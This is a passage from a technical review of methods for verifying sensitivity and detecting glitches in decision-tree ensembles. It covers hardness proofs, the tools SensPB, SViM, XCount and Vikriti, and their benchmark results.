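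Ahmad and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ensemble is sensitive to even one given feature is NP-complete for trees of depth three. They turn a 3-SAT formula into an ensemble with one tree per clause, as in the earlier hardness proof, and add a variable v with a clause that is true only when v is true. While v is false, the output is always negative. Making v true turns the output positive exactly when the other variables satisfy the formula, so the ensemble is sensitive to v exactly when the formula has a solution.

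*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is NP-hard even for stumps. Like Calzavara and colleagues' proof for large-spread ensembles, the proof starts from the problem of choosing numbers from a list of whole numbers so that they add up to a target. Suppose the list is 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. Each number gets its own yes/no feature and a stump that outputs the number for "yes" and 0 for "no". The sensitive feature gets a stump that outputs −11.5 or −10.5, depending on the feature's value. Switching that feature changes the sign of the total only if the other stumps add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do.

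If the input is known, the total of the other stumps is also known, and checking takes a few additions. Otherwise, a solver has to find the right combination, which for stumps takes polynomial time if the number of features that must stay equal is bounded.

### Searching for a pair

SensPB, the tool by Ahmad and colleagues, writes the question as pseudo-Boolean constraints (conditions on weighted sums).

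1. Each threshold gets one variable for the first input and one for the second. For features that must stay equal, the two variables must match.
2. Further variables record which nodes each input visits.
3. One weighted sum requires the first input's output to be high enough, and another requires the second input's output to be low enough.

The tool multiplies each leaf value by a precision factor α and rounds the result to a whole number, up for the first input and down for the second. This can only make a pair easier to find, so if the solver finds none, the ensemble is not sensitive at the chosen p. If it finds a pair, each output may miss its target by up to (m + 1)/α, where m is the number of trees.

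For the stumps at p = 0.15, setting α = 1 rounds stump C's −0.5 down to −1, and the solver returns a pair that falls short of the required confidence. With α = 30, it correctly returns none. Ahmad and colleagues set α to ten times the number of trees, which limits the error to about 0.1. Every pair they report at p = 0.15 therefore changes class, although a probability that should be at least 65% may be only about 63%.

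The paper presents α as a way to trade precision for time, but α made little difference in its test. On a model of 60 trees, the time stayed between 16 and 22 seconds as α rose from 100 to 1,000,000. The required confidence, p, had a much larger effect. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the time from 17 to 1,100 seconds. The starting time of 16 seconds matches the time for the model's fastest feature, so results may differ for harder features.

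The next table gives the range of times over the features tested, with p = 0.15 and a limit of one hour per feature. The last column gives the average time for a plain SMT encoding.

| Model | Trees | Depth | SensPB | SMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 3.4–23 s | 57 s |
| cod-rna | 80 | 4 | 7–13 s | 106 s |
| Two digits, robustly trained | 50 | 6 | about 15 s | over 1 h |
| Random data, 10 features | 200 | 6 | 4–125 s | over 1 h |
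| ijcnn1, robustly trained | 60 | 8 | 16 s to over 1 h | over 1 h |
| HIGGS | 100 | 8 | 130 s to over 1 h | over 1 h |

The largest ensemble that SensPB finished for every feature had 200 trees, but it was trained on random data. On the ijcnn1 and HIGGS models, SensPB reached the limit for some features without finding a pair or proving that none exists. Veritas, adapted to the same question, did worse on large models and ran out of memory on ijcnn1 after about 15 minutes.

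SensPB can find violations or prove that none exist. On the digit model, it tested ten pixels and proved that changing any one of them alone can't flip the prediction at the required confidence. On cod-rna, it found a violating pair of inputs for each of the eight features.

### Larger models and more realistic pairs

Varshney and colleagues returned to integer programming and made two main changes. First, if the path to a leaf never tests a sensitive feature, the program requires that either both inputs reach that leaf or neither does. Those leaves then cancel out of the difference between the two outputs, which makes the condition much shorter. Second, the program maximises that difference. Any valid pair would be enough, but the objective guides the solver's search.

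The tool SViM finished all 1,290 two-class test cases within an hour each on one processor core. SensPB timed out on 205 of them and the plain integer program on 153. SViM also finished all 538 cases with several classes, where the plain program timed out on 256. The paper's abstract mentions ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8, but its list of models contains no such ensemble. The 800-tree models have an average depth of 4 or 5, and the two-class models of depth 8 have 60 trees.

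Letting more features change at once made the search faster, because fewer features had to stay equal. This fits the result for stumps.

A finished run either returns a pair or proves that none exists, but a pair can describe people who are unlikely to exist. On income data, the basic search for two people who differ only in sex returned 86-year-olds who work 99 hours a week without pay and have both large capital gains and large capital losses. SViM can favour common feature values and exclude boxes that contain no training data. Together, these changes reduced the average distance between the pairs and the nearest data from 0.57 to 0.17. When boxes are excluded, however, a proof that no pair exists covers only the inputs outside them.

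### How much of the input space is sensitive?

One pair of inputs can show that a model is sensitive, but not how often. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) divide the input space along every threshold and count the sensitive regions. A region is sensitive if changing only the sensitive features, by crossing at most d thresholds, can change the output by more than a chosen gap G.

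Their tool, XCount, uses algebraic decision diagrams. These are graphs that store a function of true/false variables compactly by merging identical parts. A single diagram for the whole ensemble soon becomes too large, so XCount splits the problem:

1. It lists every pair of settings for the sensitive features that are at most d thresholds apart.
2. For each pair, it prunes two copies of every tree, subtracts one copy from the other, and adds up the differences in one diagram.
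3. It marks the combinations of the other features for which the total difference exceeds G.
4. It estimates how many different regions the results contain.

Adding the counts would count some regions more than once, because a region with sensitive neighbours on both sides appears in more than one subproblem. XCount therefore keeps a random sample of the regions. Before it adds regions from a new subproblem, it removes any in the sample that also belong to that subproblem. When the sample gets too large, XCount halves the sampling rate. If it ends with 5,000 regions in the sample at a rate of one in eight, the estimate is 40,000.

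Naik and colleagues set XCount to estimate the count to within 10% of its true value with a probability of at least 90%. They tested it on 3,194 cases from ten datasets, with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees and depths of 3 to 6, and limited each case to 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. XCount finished 1,552 cases, compared with 721 for the best general-purpose counting program and 153 for the single diagram. It finished fewer than half of the cases with more than 400 distinct thresholds in the ensemble, and it gives no estimate for a case it doesn't finish.

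An estimate of zero doesn't prove that there are no sensitive regions, since the random sampling can miss them if there are only a few. SensPB or SViM is the better choice for checking whether any exist.

The count of sensitive regions can also overstate how often the predicted class changes. In the three-stump example, with x1 as the sensitive feature, d = 1 and G = 1, all six regions count as sensitive because crossing either threshold on x1 changes the output by 2. The predicted class changes only in the three regions where x2 is at least 0.9, which cover a tenth of the input space and perhaps a smaller share of real inputs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could limit sensitivity to 1% of the input space, but checking that limit requires the sizes of the regions as well as their number.

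The number of sensitive regions seems more useful for comparing similar models. On income data, increasing the training penalty on complex trees tended to reduce that number, while accuracy stayed at about 86%.

### Outputs that jump and return

Chandra and colleagues study a failure they call a glitch, in which the output jumps and then returns as one feature increases. For example, a university might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65, a pattern that a cut-off grade alone can't produce.

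A glitch is three inputs that differ in one feature, where the middle input's output is higher or lower than both of the others. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs. The three stumps have a glitch when x2 is 0.9. As x1 rises past 0.4 and then 0.6, the output goes from −0.5 to 1.5 and back. Both jumps are 2 and the outer inputs are just over 0.2 apart, so the magnitude can be almost 10.

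Deciding whether a glitch above a given magnitude exists is NP-complete, even for trees of depth four. The proof encodes each clause of a 3-SAT formula in two trees and adds a control feature. One tree is active when the control feature is low, the other when it is high, and both output 0 in between. As the control feature increases, the total output falls from the number of true clauses to 0 and then rises again, so the size of the largest possible jump determines whether all the clauses can be true together.

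The search tool, Vikriti, uses an integer program with three copies of the input and also requires the predicted class to change and then change back. Chandra and colleagues ran it on 15 models with a limit of 5,000 seconds (about 83 minutes). The table shows results for some of these models when Vikriti checked each feature separately.

| Model | Trees | Depth | Glitch found | None exists | Timed out |
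|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, robustly trained | 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| ijcnn1, robustly trained | 60 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Web spam, robustly trained | 100 | 8 | 68 | 7 | 1 |
| Machine failure | 302 | 8 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Heart failure | 700 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 249 | 106 | 2 |
| Digits 2 and 6, robustly trained | 1,000 | 5 | 254 | 100 | 21 |

Over all 15 models, Vikriti found a glitch for about 770 features, proved that about 265 have none above the chosen magnitude, and timed out on 24. An SMT version timed out on every feature of ten of the models.

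Finding the largest glitch in a model was harder, and that search timed out on five of the 15 models. When it times out, the solver still returns the largest glitch it has found, which is real but may not be the largest in the model.

The number of glitches is high partly because the threshold for counting one was low. The minimum magnitude was 0.001 and the features ranged from 0 to 1, so two jumps of 0.001 across a feature's whole range counted as a glitch if the class changed. Many of the glitches may therefore be swings over a wide range of the feature rather than sudden ones.

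Vikriti also compares local and global search directly. A search around a single test input took less than a second, while a global search on the robustly trained web spam model took an average of 12 minutes per feature. The local searches on that model covered only changes of up to 0.004 and found no glitches.

Vikriti found a glitch in how a breast cancer model responds to a measure of how dented the cell outlines are. As the measure rose from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then 0.0539, the predicted probability of cancer went from 80% to 29% and back to 71%. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. But the input has a standard error of −0.6 for the cell radius, and a standard error can't be negative, so no real patient could have these values. Restricting each feature to its possible range, which the integer program allows, would exclude this input.
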